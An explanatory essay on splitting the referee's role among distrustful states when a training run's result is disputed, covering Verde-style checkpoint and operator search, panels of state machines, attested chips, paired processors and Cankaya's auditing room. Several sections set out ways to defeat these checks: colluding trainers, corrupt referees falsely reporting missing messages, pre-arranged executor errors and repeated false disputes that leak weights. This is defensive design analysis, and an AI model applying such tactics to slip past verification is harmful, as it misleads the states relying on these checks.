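# Dividing the referee's role in disputes over AI training among parties that distrust each other

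## The referee's task in a dispute over a training run

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and someone who receives only the finished model cannot easily tell how the developer made it. This matters when a customer has paid for training on particular data, or when a government has promised other governments that its laboratories will stay below some limit on computing power. If one party (the claimant) states the result of a training run and another (the challenger) disputes it, a third party has to decide between them, ideally without repeating months of computing.

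Cryptographers have a method for settling such disputes called refereed delegation. Both parties run the same computation, a protocol narrows their disagreement to one small operation, and a referee with modest equipment repeats that operation to see who went wrong. The method assumes that both sides accept the referee, but rival states may find no person, institution or machine that suits them both. The obvious remedy is to split the role among a panel of several states, institutions or chip makers. Each member performs the check or vouches for it, and a ruling needs a majority or unanimous vote. No published design seems to cover exactly this arrangement, though most of its parts exist. How well they fit together depends on the referee's duties, which involve little computing but quite a lot of record-keeping.

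### Checkpoints, hashes and commitments

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, and training changes them in small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of data through the network, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights using a rule called the optimizer, which also keeps some running figures. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's figures. Anyone with enough hardware can compute the next checkpoint from the current one, the next batch of data and the training code. A run of n steps is therefore a chain of checkpoints, C₀ → C₁ → … → Cₙ, from a starting point both parties accept to the finished model.

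Comparing checkpoints directly is awkward, because the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model fill 32 gigabytes at four bytes each. The parties compare hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256, and the same data always give the same string. The useful property here is collision resistance: nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A party that has handed over the hash of a checkpoint can't later pretend that it had a different checkpoint. Such a hash is a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. (The hiding is weaker than the fixing. Anyone who already holds a copy of the data, or can guess it, can hash the copy and see whether the strings match.)

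A Merkle tree does the same for a long list. Its maker hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. The root commits its maker to the whole list. To prove later that an item was on the list, a party shows the item and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the path up to the root. For a list of 4,096 items, that path has 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. A party cannot produce such a path for an item that was never on the list.

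### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed the protocol in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) for cloud computing rather than treaties. A weak client gives the same job to several cloud servers it doesn't trust and learns the correct answer as long as one server is honest. The protocol covers any efficiently computable function and needs only a collision-resistant hash function. The three also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on live clouds. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that takes a single round but handles a narrower class of computations.

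If two servers start from the same state and finish in different ones, they must have gone from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. In *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), the client finds that step by binary search. It asks both servers to commit to their state halfway through the computation. If the commitments match, it asks about the three-quarter mark, and if they differ, about the one-quarter mark. A computation of 10,000 steps takes at most 14 questions. The client then verifies the step where the servers diverged and knows which one to ignore.

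A client that polls five servers and believes the majority needs three of them to be honest. With refereed delegation it needs only one, and van den Hooff and colleagues stress that this holds even when all the dishonest servers cooperate. The client is checking a fact, so it doesn't matter how many servers give the same wrong answer.

Dividing the referee's role among a panel that rules by vote brings back the need for an assumption about how many members are honest. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for checking outsourced training in which a committee with an odd number of members replays randomly chosen stretches of a run, and it assumes that most of the members are honest. The original protocol avoided such an assumption by having one referee whom everybody trusted.

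The refereed model has been tested mainly on blockchains. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), it is central to systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism, which accept a result by default and start a dispute only when someone challenges it. In this setting, the referee can be a program that runs on the blockchain itself. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* covers the particular difficulties of this arrangement.

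### How Verde finds the disputed operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) applied the method to machine learning in *Verde*. They measured around 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an eight-billion-parameter model, so hashing after every one of 10,000 steps would take almost 42 hours. In their protocol, each party (called a "trainer") therefore saves and hashes checkpoints only at intervals, and later adds more checkpoints within the disputed part of the run.

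For example, in a run of 10,000 steps with 100 checkpoint hashes per round, each trainer first sends the referee its hashes for steps 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The referee compares the two lists, which match up to step 6,300 and differ at step 6,400. Both trainers go back to their checkpoint at 6,300, rerun the next 100 steps, and send a hash for each one. These match up to step 6,347 and differ at step 6,348. After two rounds, the referee has narrowed the dispute to one step out of 10,000. It has received 200 hashes from each trainer, about 6,400 bytes per trainer, and has not yet run any of the training itself.

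Each trainer repeats a share of the run equal to 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of hashes per round. This is about 1 per cent for N = 100 and a little over 5 per cent for N = 20. Fewer checkpoints mean more repetition but take less disk space. Arun and colleagues estimate that storing the weights of the eight-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100. They dropped binary search because sending a hundred short hashes at once is quicker in practice than many exchanges.

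To rerun step 6,348 itself, the referee would have to receive a whole checkpoint and own hardware able to train the model, so it continues the search inside the step. Software can represent a training step as a graph of operators (such as matrix multiplications and additions) in a fixed order, with arrays of numbers called tensors passing between them. For every operator, each trainer writes a record of what the operator is, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and the hashes of its input and output tensors. Each trainer then sends the referee a list of the hashes of these records, which is about 131 kilobytes for a graph of 4,096 operators. The referee finds the first place where the two lists differ, say operator 2,731, and asks both trainers to reveal that record.

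A dishonest trainer might try to commit to one version of the computation while the referee searches through steps, then switch to another when the search reaches operators. Arun and colleagues prevent this by defining a checkpoint's hash as the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are these same operator records. The referee computes the root from each trainer's list and compares it with the hash that trainer committed to for step 6,348.

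The referee's next step depends on where the two opened records differ. They may differ in the structure of the graph. For example, one trainer may have a multiplication where the other has an addition, or may take an input from a different place. The referee knows which model both were supposed to train, so it looks up the correct structure and rules on that basis.

If the trainers instead disagree about the hash of an input, the referee traces the input to its source. If it comes from the starting checkpoint, as a weight matrix would, it must appear in the Merkle tree that both trainers accepted for step 6,347, and only the honest trainer can supply the path to the root. If it comes from an earlier operator, the referee opens that operator's record, which lists the true hash among its outputs. Both trainers agree on that record because record 2,731 was the first to differ.

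In the remaining case, the records match on structure and inputs but differ in the hash of an output. One trainer has done the arithmetic wrong, and the referee has to recompute something for the only time in the procedure. It gets the input tensors from the trainers, runs the operator, hashes the result and checks which trainer's hash matches. This works only if the referee's hardware reproduces an honest trainer's arithmetic to the last bit. *Verde* estimates that this step takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operator in most language models can be split into pieces that each need dozens of megabytes of memory, and if that is still too much for the referee, the parties can narrow the dispute further.

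This final decision, by comparison or by recomputation, is the one-step check. Any ministry with a laptop can compare hashes and follow a path up a Merkle tree. But a dispute over an output hash requires recomputation, so each panel member who wants to judge it independently needs suitable hardware and access to the actual numbers inside the disputed model.

### One honest trainer, and who it could be

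*Verde* guarantees that if one trainer is honest, the referee accepts that trainer's output and proves every other output wrong. With more than two trainers, the referee takes them in pairs or runs a knockout tournament. The method at least doubles the computing, because at least two trainers do the same work. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs of correct execution, which require at least ten thousand times as much computing as the program itself.

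The guarantee fails if every trainer is dishonest. The referee still exposes all but one of them, then accepts the false output of the one that remains. If the trainers coordinate, they can all report the same false output, in which case there is no dispute and nobody calls the referee. Adding referees does not help, because even fifty honest ones would each carry out the check correctly, find that the remaining trainer had not lost, and vote for the false result. A panel protects the parties against a bad referee, but they have to guard against a false result through their choice of trainers.

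Arun and colleagues therefore ask for trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as they might if they rented from the same data centre. Rivalry between the parties may be a substitute for honesty. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) extend the refereed setting to questions about a model's accuracy. Their definition requires one honest party, but they note that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both parties are strategic and want opposite outcomes, and they cite real-world uses in which parties benefit from telling the truth. Two hostile states usually fit that description, but not when both want to hide a training run from everyone else.

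In a dispute between states, it is hard to choose who should repeat the training. The rival has the motive and perhaps the chips, but it would need the claimant's data, code and starting weights, which the claimant probably most wants to keep secret. A second laboratory in the claimant's own country could protect those secrets but would not be independent. Writers on treaty verification mostly look for a neutral place to do the work. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits Yonadav Shavit with proposing that the two sides agree on a neutral, jointly trusted cluster of computers for running verification protocols. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss re-running part of a state's declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and call the shared infrastructure "a tall order".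 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need to be built.

Refereed delegation somewhat reduces how much both sides must trust the shared cluster, though this is an inference that none of these authors states. The two sides would need no referee if they believed whatever the cluster computed, but with one, they only have to trust it to keep secrets. If its result differs from the claimant's, the cluster and the claimant go through the search like any other pair of trainers, and the cluster loses if somebody has tampered with it.

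The cluster also does not have to repeat the whole run. If it replays a hundred steps from the claimant's committed checkpoint at step 6,300 and gets a different hash for step 6,400, that is enough to open a dispute over those hundred steps. However, an error in a stretch that nobody replays goes unnoticed.

The referee settles only whether the stated result follows from the stated inputs, whoever the trainers are. It does not settle whether a state ran something else on chips it never declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate goal with its own methods.

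### What a corrupt referee can do

Published protocols tend to assume, with some justification, that the referee is honest. In *Verde*, the referee may be the client who ordered the work, and a client has little reason to cheat itself. A referee between two states doesn't have the client's stake in a correct result, and a government may pressure it.

The most obvious way for the referee to abuse its role is to rule falsely. It can misread a record, or announce that operator 2,731 produces the claimant's output when it produces the challenger's. The losing trainer will know at once, since it holds the inputs and can repeat the operation, but it will have trouble convincing anyone who is not allowed to see those inputs.

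A referee can also decline to rule, which is easier to excuse than a lie because the referee can blame failed equipment, an unreadable file or the need for further study. Who benefits depends on the default. In *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking the output of neural networks, a coordinator adjudicates disputes, and a result becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set window. If a treaty likewise let results stand until a referee overturned them, a failure to rule would favour the claimant, whereas it would favour the challenger if results counted only after confirmation.

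A referee can also leak confidential material. Verde's referee has the model's graph, its starting weights and the training data before any dispute begins, and it receives tensors from inside the run whenever it has to recompute. Su and colleagues state that OVIG gives no data privacy during disputes. Adding members to a panel that decides by majority makes a false ruling harder to arrange, but if every member sees the inputs, each new member is another possible source of a leak.

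Finally, the referee handles the parties' messages, so it can falsely report that a hash never arrived, that a challenge came a day late, or that the lists first differ at step 7,000 rather than 6,348. All these protocols have time limits. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that congestion or hostile nodes can delay the messages each step of a dispute depends on, so designers allow windows of several days. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a scheme for monitoring large training runs, treats a refusal to cooperate with the checks as a sign of guilt in itself, as in a financial audit. Baker and colleagues report a similar presumption in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such a rule, a referee can convict a state that sent everything by falsely reporting that nothing arrived, without altering any data.

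### Whether a published step needs a trusted referee

One could object that nobody needs to trust a referee, single or divided, because the disputed operation is a small piece of deterministic arithmetic. If its inputs are published, anyone can repeat it.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) come as close as anyone to demonstrating this in *OPEN-1B*. At Gensyn, the company behind *Verde*, they trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that different kinds of hardware reproduce every operation bit for bit. They released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every hundred steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with a consumer graphics card or an Apple laptop can replay any step and compare the hash. No single auditor could replay the whole run, so the idea is that many auditors each certify a step and together cover the run.

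Donaghy and colleagues estimate that this openness made training cost about five times as much as ordinary optimized training. That figure excludes the hashing of each step. With hashing included, the multiple is nearer seven by their own throughput measurements. They could afford about a tenth of the training data used for a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on standard tests. Still, for a run like this one, the objection is right about false rulings. Anyone who checked would contradict a referee who lied about step 6,348, and a referee who refused to rule would be more of a nuisance than a danger.

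In most training runs that states would dispute, unlike this one, the inputs are secret. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) describes two options for a quite different use, an AI model that matches orders in a market. Under open replay, the model is public and anyone can re-run a decision and challenge it, but this risks exposing a proprietary model. Under permissioned replay, the weights stay encrypted, and a committee that jointly holds the keys re-runs the decision and signs the outcome. The model can stay confidential, but users must again trust a set of verifiers.

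Publishing only the inputs of one operator per dispute is safe only while disputes are rare. A single dispute reveals dozens of megabytes out of 32 gigabytes, which is tolerable. But a dishonest challenger can choose which tensors are published, because it decides where its computation departs from the honest one. At 32 megabytes per dispute, a thousand false disputes would cover all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model. This is arithmetic and not a documented attack, and penalties for losing a dispute would discourage it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, might avoid the problem, with the drawback already mentioned.

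Publication also doesn't establish when messages arrived or whether they met their deadlines. Anyone can recompute the output of operator 2,731, but that won't show whether the challenger's message arrived on Tuesday or Thursday. The soundness of the check can also depend on the order of events. Su and colleagues choose the stretches to audit at random after the provider has committed to its results, because a provider who knew the selection beforehand could cheat everywhere else. They rely on a blockchain to fix that order. Two states would need a log that neither can alter and both accept, and whoever keeps it holds part of the referee's power even if anyone can check the arithmetic.

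A ruling also has consequences that a correct calculation alone doesn't. In *TAO*, the loser of a dispute pays a penalty, and in OVIG, a provider is paid only if every sampled stretch passes. Between states, the consequence might be a sanction or a formal finding of breach, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. Even if many outsiders repeat the operation and agree that the claimant lied, the treaty still needs a body with the authority to declare it, and a state that the calculation has gone against has a strong reason to contest that authority instead of the result.

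## Ways to divide the referee's task among states, institutions and hardware makers

A treaty could give that authority to a panel in at least four ways. Each state on the panel could repeat the disputed operation on its own machine. Chips from several manufacturers could run it and sign the result. Processors built by rival blocs could run it behind a shared exit that stays shut until their outputs match. Or the duties could be split among separate bodies, with one receiving the evidence, another recomputing and a third certifying the outcome. The third option is closest to an existing plan, the auditing facility drafted in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). The other three combine parts designed for other purposes.

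In the dispute over operator 2,731, the parties agree on everything except the hash of the output. Whoever judges it needs both parties' records for the operator, the records' Merkle paths, and the input tensors.

### A machine for every state

Suppose five states hold seats. Each receives the records, the paths and the tensors, and checks that the tensors' hashes match the ones both parties accepted. It then runs the operator, hashes the result and signs a verdict for the claimant, the challenger or neither. A voting rule combines the five verdicts into a ruling.

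Each state relies only on its own trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must work correctly for its check to be sound, so it doesn't have to trust another state's equipment. This base can be quite small because the check takes little computation and isn't urgent. A ministry could use a slow, domestically made processor, as long as its arithmetic agrees with everyone else's to the last bit.

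Even with good equipment, a state can run the operator correctly, see that its ally has lied, and still sign a verdict in the ally's favor. The holders of the other seats would notice, but they would struggle to prove it to outsiders, just as the victim of a single corrupt referee would.

Sending the tensors to five capitals also gives five intelligence services a piece of the disputed model. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for checking AI agreements between parties that distrust each other's hardware, describes ways to repeat a computation without exposing it. The inspecting side can do it inside an enclosure that the inspected side controls, or the inspected side can do it inside an enclosure that the inspector controls. (The third option is a zero-knowledge proof.)

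Under the first option, a panel of five states would bring machines into a guarded room on the claimant's premises, and only verdicts would leave. This works only if the claimant can be sure that the five foreign machines, none of which it can fully inspect, send out nothing else. The second option suits a panel poorly, because the claimant would recompute its own disputed step while the panel guarded the door.

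### Chips that sign their results

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that stays protected even if an attacker controls the operating system. The chip hashes the program running there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement, called an attestation, can also cover the program's output. Someone can then learn remotely which program ran and what it produced, without seeing the data.

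*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system built on this basis for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model they are not allowed to see. The company trains the model on ordinary accelerators. During training, it saves the numbers at the edges of small blocks of the computation, such as four layers of the network over three training steps, and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards, the customer picks a block to check. A trusted execution environment on the company's side loads the saved numbers, confirms their hashes, repeats the block and reports only whether the results agree. In tests on real hardware with several open models, AFTUNE slowed training only modestly.

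This is nearly the one-step check, and a single operator is a smaller job than an AFTUNE block. But AFTUNE accepts results that agree within a tolerance, whereas a referee comparing hashes needs an exact match. AFTUNE also assumes that the trusted execution environment is secure, so the customer still has to trust the environment's maker.

A panel of chips from, say, an American, a Chinese and a European manufacturer could avoid relying on a single chip maker. Nobody seems to have published such a scheme, but the steps follow from how attestation works. Both parties review the checking program and record its hash. The claimant encrypts the tensors so that only the three chips can decrypt them. Each chip runs the disputed operator and signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, the inputs and the output, so each manufacturer's signing key in effect counts as one vote. The panel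 then checks whether the output hash matches the claimant's or the challenger's.

A panel that relies on hardware attestations leaves better evidence than five governments do. Anyone can check an attestation against the maker's public key, so a party that has lost unfairly can publish the signed attestations without revealing the tensors.

In exchange, the parties have to trust the makers, or at least enough of them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that Nvidia already sells AI chips with these features, but that it did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and that a capable state might find other flaws. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into AI chips. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial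 vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Using three makers helps only if no government can pressure two of them and their chips don't share a weakness.

Purpose-built devices might deserve more trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world and signs claims about what the chip has done. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its signing key and can ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

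Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the same series, estimate that such processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI work if manufacturers built them into their accelerators. A panel could start sooner, since it needs only a handful of devices. It would have to be careful about software updates, because one bad update could corrupt every device that installed it. Petrie and Aarne propose that the devices accept an update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorized it.

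### Paired processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, consider an option for countries that can't agree to trust a single design. Each of two blocs would design and manufacture a security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other bloc had built in the same one. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device, provided they believed that the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication is acceptable, since it might raise the overhead of the security measures from 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

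They leave the engineering open. Some mechanism has to compare the two processors' outputs, and the second processor would be pointless if either bloc could tamper with that mechanism. The comparison therefore still needs a secure enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each designed and produced by a different bloc.

A referee built this way would also be vulnerable to sabotage. The owner of an AI chip wants the outputs to match, because they lose an expensive machine if the device locks, but a party about to lose a dispute might want it to lock. If that party's bloc made one of the processors, it could have the processor return nonsense and so prevent a ruling.

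### Cankaya's auditing environment

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the matching principle to a whole room. The plan is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and the facility does not exist yet. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides can trust, but according to Cankaya they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a saboteur can hide a flaw in a chip by altering the chemical doping of the silicon, without adding any components. Cankaya's plan therefore lets each party bring its own machine and tightly limits what the machines can send out, instead of relying on one machine that everybody trusts.

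The draft involves two states, one that is inspected (the "prover") and one that inspects it (the "verifier"). Devices on the network links of the prover's data centre hash the traffic that passes, and both states store the hashes. The prover keeps the data themselves, which never leave its premises. The auditing environment is in the same data centre and contains at least three small computer clusters, one belonging to the prover, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Each cluster serves as its owner's trusted computing base and has its own supply chain, hardware and software. Together the clusters might fill only three server racks, and they connect to outside networks only through links that the design controls.

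An audit goes through these steps:

1. The inspecting state picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends them into the room over a one-way link.
2. The inspected state supplies the data behind those hashes, a description of what they represent, and the technical settings for repeating the computation.
3. Optical splitters copy these inputs to all the clusters, so that everyone works from the same material.
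4. Each cluster reassembles the data and checks them against the hashes and the description.
5. Each cluster repeats the computation, which may be a training step or an answer from a finished model.
6. Each cluster screens the work for breaches of the agreement, such as the use of an unapproved model.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
8. Both states receive a short message. If all is well, it may contain only the hashes under audit, and otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

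An audit can also end early. If the inspected state can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, the state may have misdescribed its work or its settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, no message leaves. The draft calls for an investigation in the last two cases, which are unclear, but doesn't specify the rules for one.

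Both states have to trust only the parts that steer the data, and these contain no computing logic. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The one-way link has a laser but no receiver at one end and a receiver but no laser at the other, and the inspected state can monitor it for light travelling the wrong way. If inspecting a component requires taking it apart, technicians should be able to replace it at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

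Outgoing messages need more care, because the inspecting state's cluster has seen secret data, and its light signals might carry some of that data hidden in their timing or modulation. The inspected state therefore installs a relay that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and forwards messages in batches or at random times. This removes anything hidden in the signal. But the relay could alter the verdict, so a splitter behind it returns a copy to the cluster that sent the message. Neither state can look inside the other's device, but each can check what it sent. Cankaya wants this much caution because even a few leaked bits could matter when the machines work directly on model weights and training data.

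### The instructor and the executor

Repeating a training step of a large model takes AI accelerators, which are so complicated that a state may not be able to secure even its own. Cankaya therefore divides each party's equipment into an instructor, a small device whose logic is simple enough for its owner to verify mathematically, and an executor, a fast, off-the-shelf accelerator that nobody has to trust. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of the disputed computation but withholds the claimed output, because the executor could otherwise return that output without doing the computation. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the claimed output.

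Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent, a design in which a simple "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's results before anything leaves the computer. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which suggests such a guard can stay small. TrustGuard had a single sentry that everyone trusted, whereas Cankaya gives each party its own instructor.

Withholding the claim stops an executor from copying an answer, but not from reproducing an error that its maker and the claimant arranged beforehand. For instance, they might agree that whenever the first number in a tensor ends in certain digits, the last number of the output should be slightly too large. The claimant's hardware and the executor would then produce the same false output without any contact during the dispute. Every seat with such an executor would rule for the claimant, so the seats need executors from different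 makers. Cankaya's demand for independent supply chains supports the same conclusion.

### Judging a Verde dispute in the same room

Cankaya's environment audits a state's declared work by sampling it. By Cankaya's figures, if 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is enough to catch a state that cheats regularly. But if only one step in 10,000 is wrong, replaying 300 random steps has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Verde's search finds that step directly, provided an honest challenger has repeated the run. A panel would therefore have to use the environment differently for such a dispute, and the following changes are inferences from the two designs.

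Most of them make the job easier. The evidence would be the two records, their Merkle paths and the input tensors, instead of a long stretch of network traffic. The claimant could supply the tensors by itself, because both parties have already agreed on their hashes, and the challenger would only have to send its record and the path. The clusters would no longer have to reassemble traffic or judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose, tasks that take a lot of software and give attackers more to exploit. Because only one operator would have to be run, an ordinary processor might replace the executor. The outgoing message would need only three possible values: "claimant", "challenger" or "neither".

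The comparison at the exit is harder to adapt. If the inspected state is the claimant and the inspecting state is the challenger, each owns a cluster that can block the ruling by disagreeing. The losing side has a strong incentive to do so, particularly if the treaty's default favours it. A blocked message at least triggers an investigation in an audit, where the state under investigation wants to look innocent, but the losing side in an open dispute may prefer an investigation to defeat.

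Cankaya's matching rule both keeps secrets in and settles the verdict. A panel could separate these two jobs. The claimant's device would check only that the outgoing message has one of the three permitted values, and would have to let through any message that does. The claimant would have to accept that a dishonest panel member could leak a little information about the data through its choice of verdict. The neutral clusters' votes alone would then settle the dispute. However, with the minimum of three clusters, only one is left when the parties' own clusters stop voting, which means a single referee again. A panel would need several neutral clusters in addition to the parties' own.

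### Separate bodies for separate duties

Treaty negotiators could also divide the work among three bodies. A registry would receive and date the parties' messages, a technical body would recompute the operator, and a treaty council would certify the outcome. The registry would tell the technical body which operator to run and which input hashes to expect, but withhold the rival output hashes. The claimant would send the tensors directly to the technical body, which would report the hash of its result to the council. The council would then get the rival output hashes from the registry, check which one matches, and issue the ruling.

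On its own, giving each duty to a single body makes a ruling more fragile, because the other bodies can't outvote a dishonest one as members of a five-seat panel doing the same work could. The registry can falsely claim that a message came late, the technical body can report a false hash, and the council can refuse to certify. If each does its job properly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three do so only 86 per cent of the time.

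One advantage is that no single body sees both the tensors, which go to the technical body, and the claims, which go to the council. Cankaya's executor similarly works without knowing what the instructor knows. To help a dishonest claimant, the technical body would have to learn the claimant's false hash, because a made-up result would match neither party's. The claimant could tell it the hash, but that would take a conspiracy between two organizations and might leave a trail. Another advantage is that only one body has to be trusted with the secrets, instead of five.

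Existing proposals describe how to receive and recompute evidence in more detail than how to certify it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway device that hashes the traffic into and out of a data centre and leaves any later replay to a separate facility. An optical splitter gives the inspected state a copy of every hash on its way to the inspecting state, so both receive it at almost the same moment and can record the time independently. A registry that worked this way could hardly deny that a message had arrived unless the opposing party supported the lie.

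The gateway also produces random numbers that neither side can rig. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. A registry could use the same method to choose which of several technical bodies hears a case. So far the gateway is only a specification, which Cankaya and colleagues simulated in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

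The recomputing could take place in what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. A third state or an international institution would run it, both parties would inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The inspected state's own data centre first produces commitments to its work, which both parties hold, and then sends the underlying data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Software there checks the data against the commitments and runs the inspecting state's tests, whose content can stay secret. Both parties learn the results, and the centre deletes the data in a way that they can verify. Harack and colleagues also mention that a sealed facility could signal a one-bit result with a flag visible from far outside.

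They favour neutral territory, whereas Cankaya puts the auditing room on the inspected state's premises to keep that state's secrets inside the country. Neutral territory gives the inspecting state less reason to suspect interference, but the host country could seize the building. Each party might therefore reserve the right to wipe or destroy every storage device there. A claimant may accept these risks more readily for a dispute than for a full audit, because a dispute exposes very little of the model.

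Harack and colleagues also suggest setting up several neutral centres in different countries, which could check important questions independently. This would restore some of the protection lost by dividing duties, since three centres could each recompute operator 2,731 and two honest ones could outvote a dishonest one. The registry and the council would still be single points of failure. More fundamentally, the centres would face security problems that nobody has publicly shown how to solve robustly. Harack and colleagues consider the centres' feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

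They take no position on whether states need an international institution to certify the result. They do say that institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states have to carry out a complicated procedure together, which is the case with a divided referee.

### The four arrangements side by side

The table applies each arrangement to a dispute over the output of a single operator.

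| Arrangement | Inputs | Steps | Output | What the parties must trust | Nearest published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine for every state | Every state gets both records, the Merkle paths and the tensors | Each state runs the operator and compares hashes | One signed verdict per state | Each state's own machine; enough governments to report honestly; all of them to keep the tensors secret | *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, for two parties |
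| Chips that sign their results | Every chip gets the agreed program and the encrypted tensors | Each chip runs the operator and signs the hashes of program, inputs and output | One attestation per maker | Enough makers, their signing keys and the physical protection of the chips | Jin and colleagues, without the use of rival makers |
| Outputs that must match | Every processor gets an identical copy of the evidence | Each processor runs the operator, and a comparison takes place before release | One message, or none if the outputs differ | At least one of the processors; the shared enclosure, or the splitters, one-way links and guards | Aarne and Petrie for chips; Cankaya for a room |
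| Separate bodies for separate duties | The registry gets the messages, the technical body the tensors, and the council the claims | The registry dates the evidence, the technical body recomputes, and the council compares and certifies | One certified ruling | Every body in its own duty; the technical body to keep the tensors secret | Cankaya and colleagues for receiving evidence; Harack and colleagues for recomputing |

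## Getting the same answer from different referees' hardware

All four arrangements assume that honest machines running operator 2,731 on the same inputs will produce the same output down to the last bit. Ordinary AI hardware often doesn't. Two chips can both do the arithmetic correctly and still produce different hashes, and then honest panel members will sign conflicting verdicts.

### Why honest machines disagree

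Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation and keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version keeps about seven decimal digits, so the hardware has to round after almost every operation. Because of the rounding, the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

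The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,999. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the hardware rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which means adding long lists of products. A chip splits each list among many small units that work in parallel, then combines their partial sums in a pattern that depends on its design. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only four products, whose exact sum is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returns 0. The paper also reports that the A100's generation of chips adds products in two groups of eight, while the later Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit during the addition.

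Results also depend on software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared A100s rented from two cloud companies and got identical results, but changing the major version of Nvidia's software shifted a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. Results also tended to change with the batch size, the number of requests the chip processed together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

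Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", which makes a machine repeat its own results. Donaghy and colleagues call this determinism and distinguish it from bitwise reproducibility, where different machines give the same answer. Determinism isn't enough for a panel, because a run can repeat perfectly on one chip and still give a different result on another.

Changing one bit of a hash's input produces an unrelated string, so the panel can't tell from two hashes whether the outputs differ by a rounding error or by a deliberate change to the model. Suppose the claimant trained on A100s, the challenger repeated the run on Hopper chips, and both were honest. Their checkpoints would differ almost from the start. Verde's search would lead to the first operator where the rounding differed, and the panel would have to decide who had cheated when neither had. Two panel members with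 A100s would vote for the claimant, two with Hopper chips for the challenger, and one with a home-made processor for neither. The ruling would therefore depend on which chips the panel members used.

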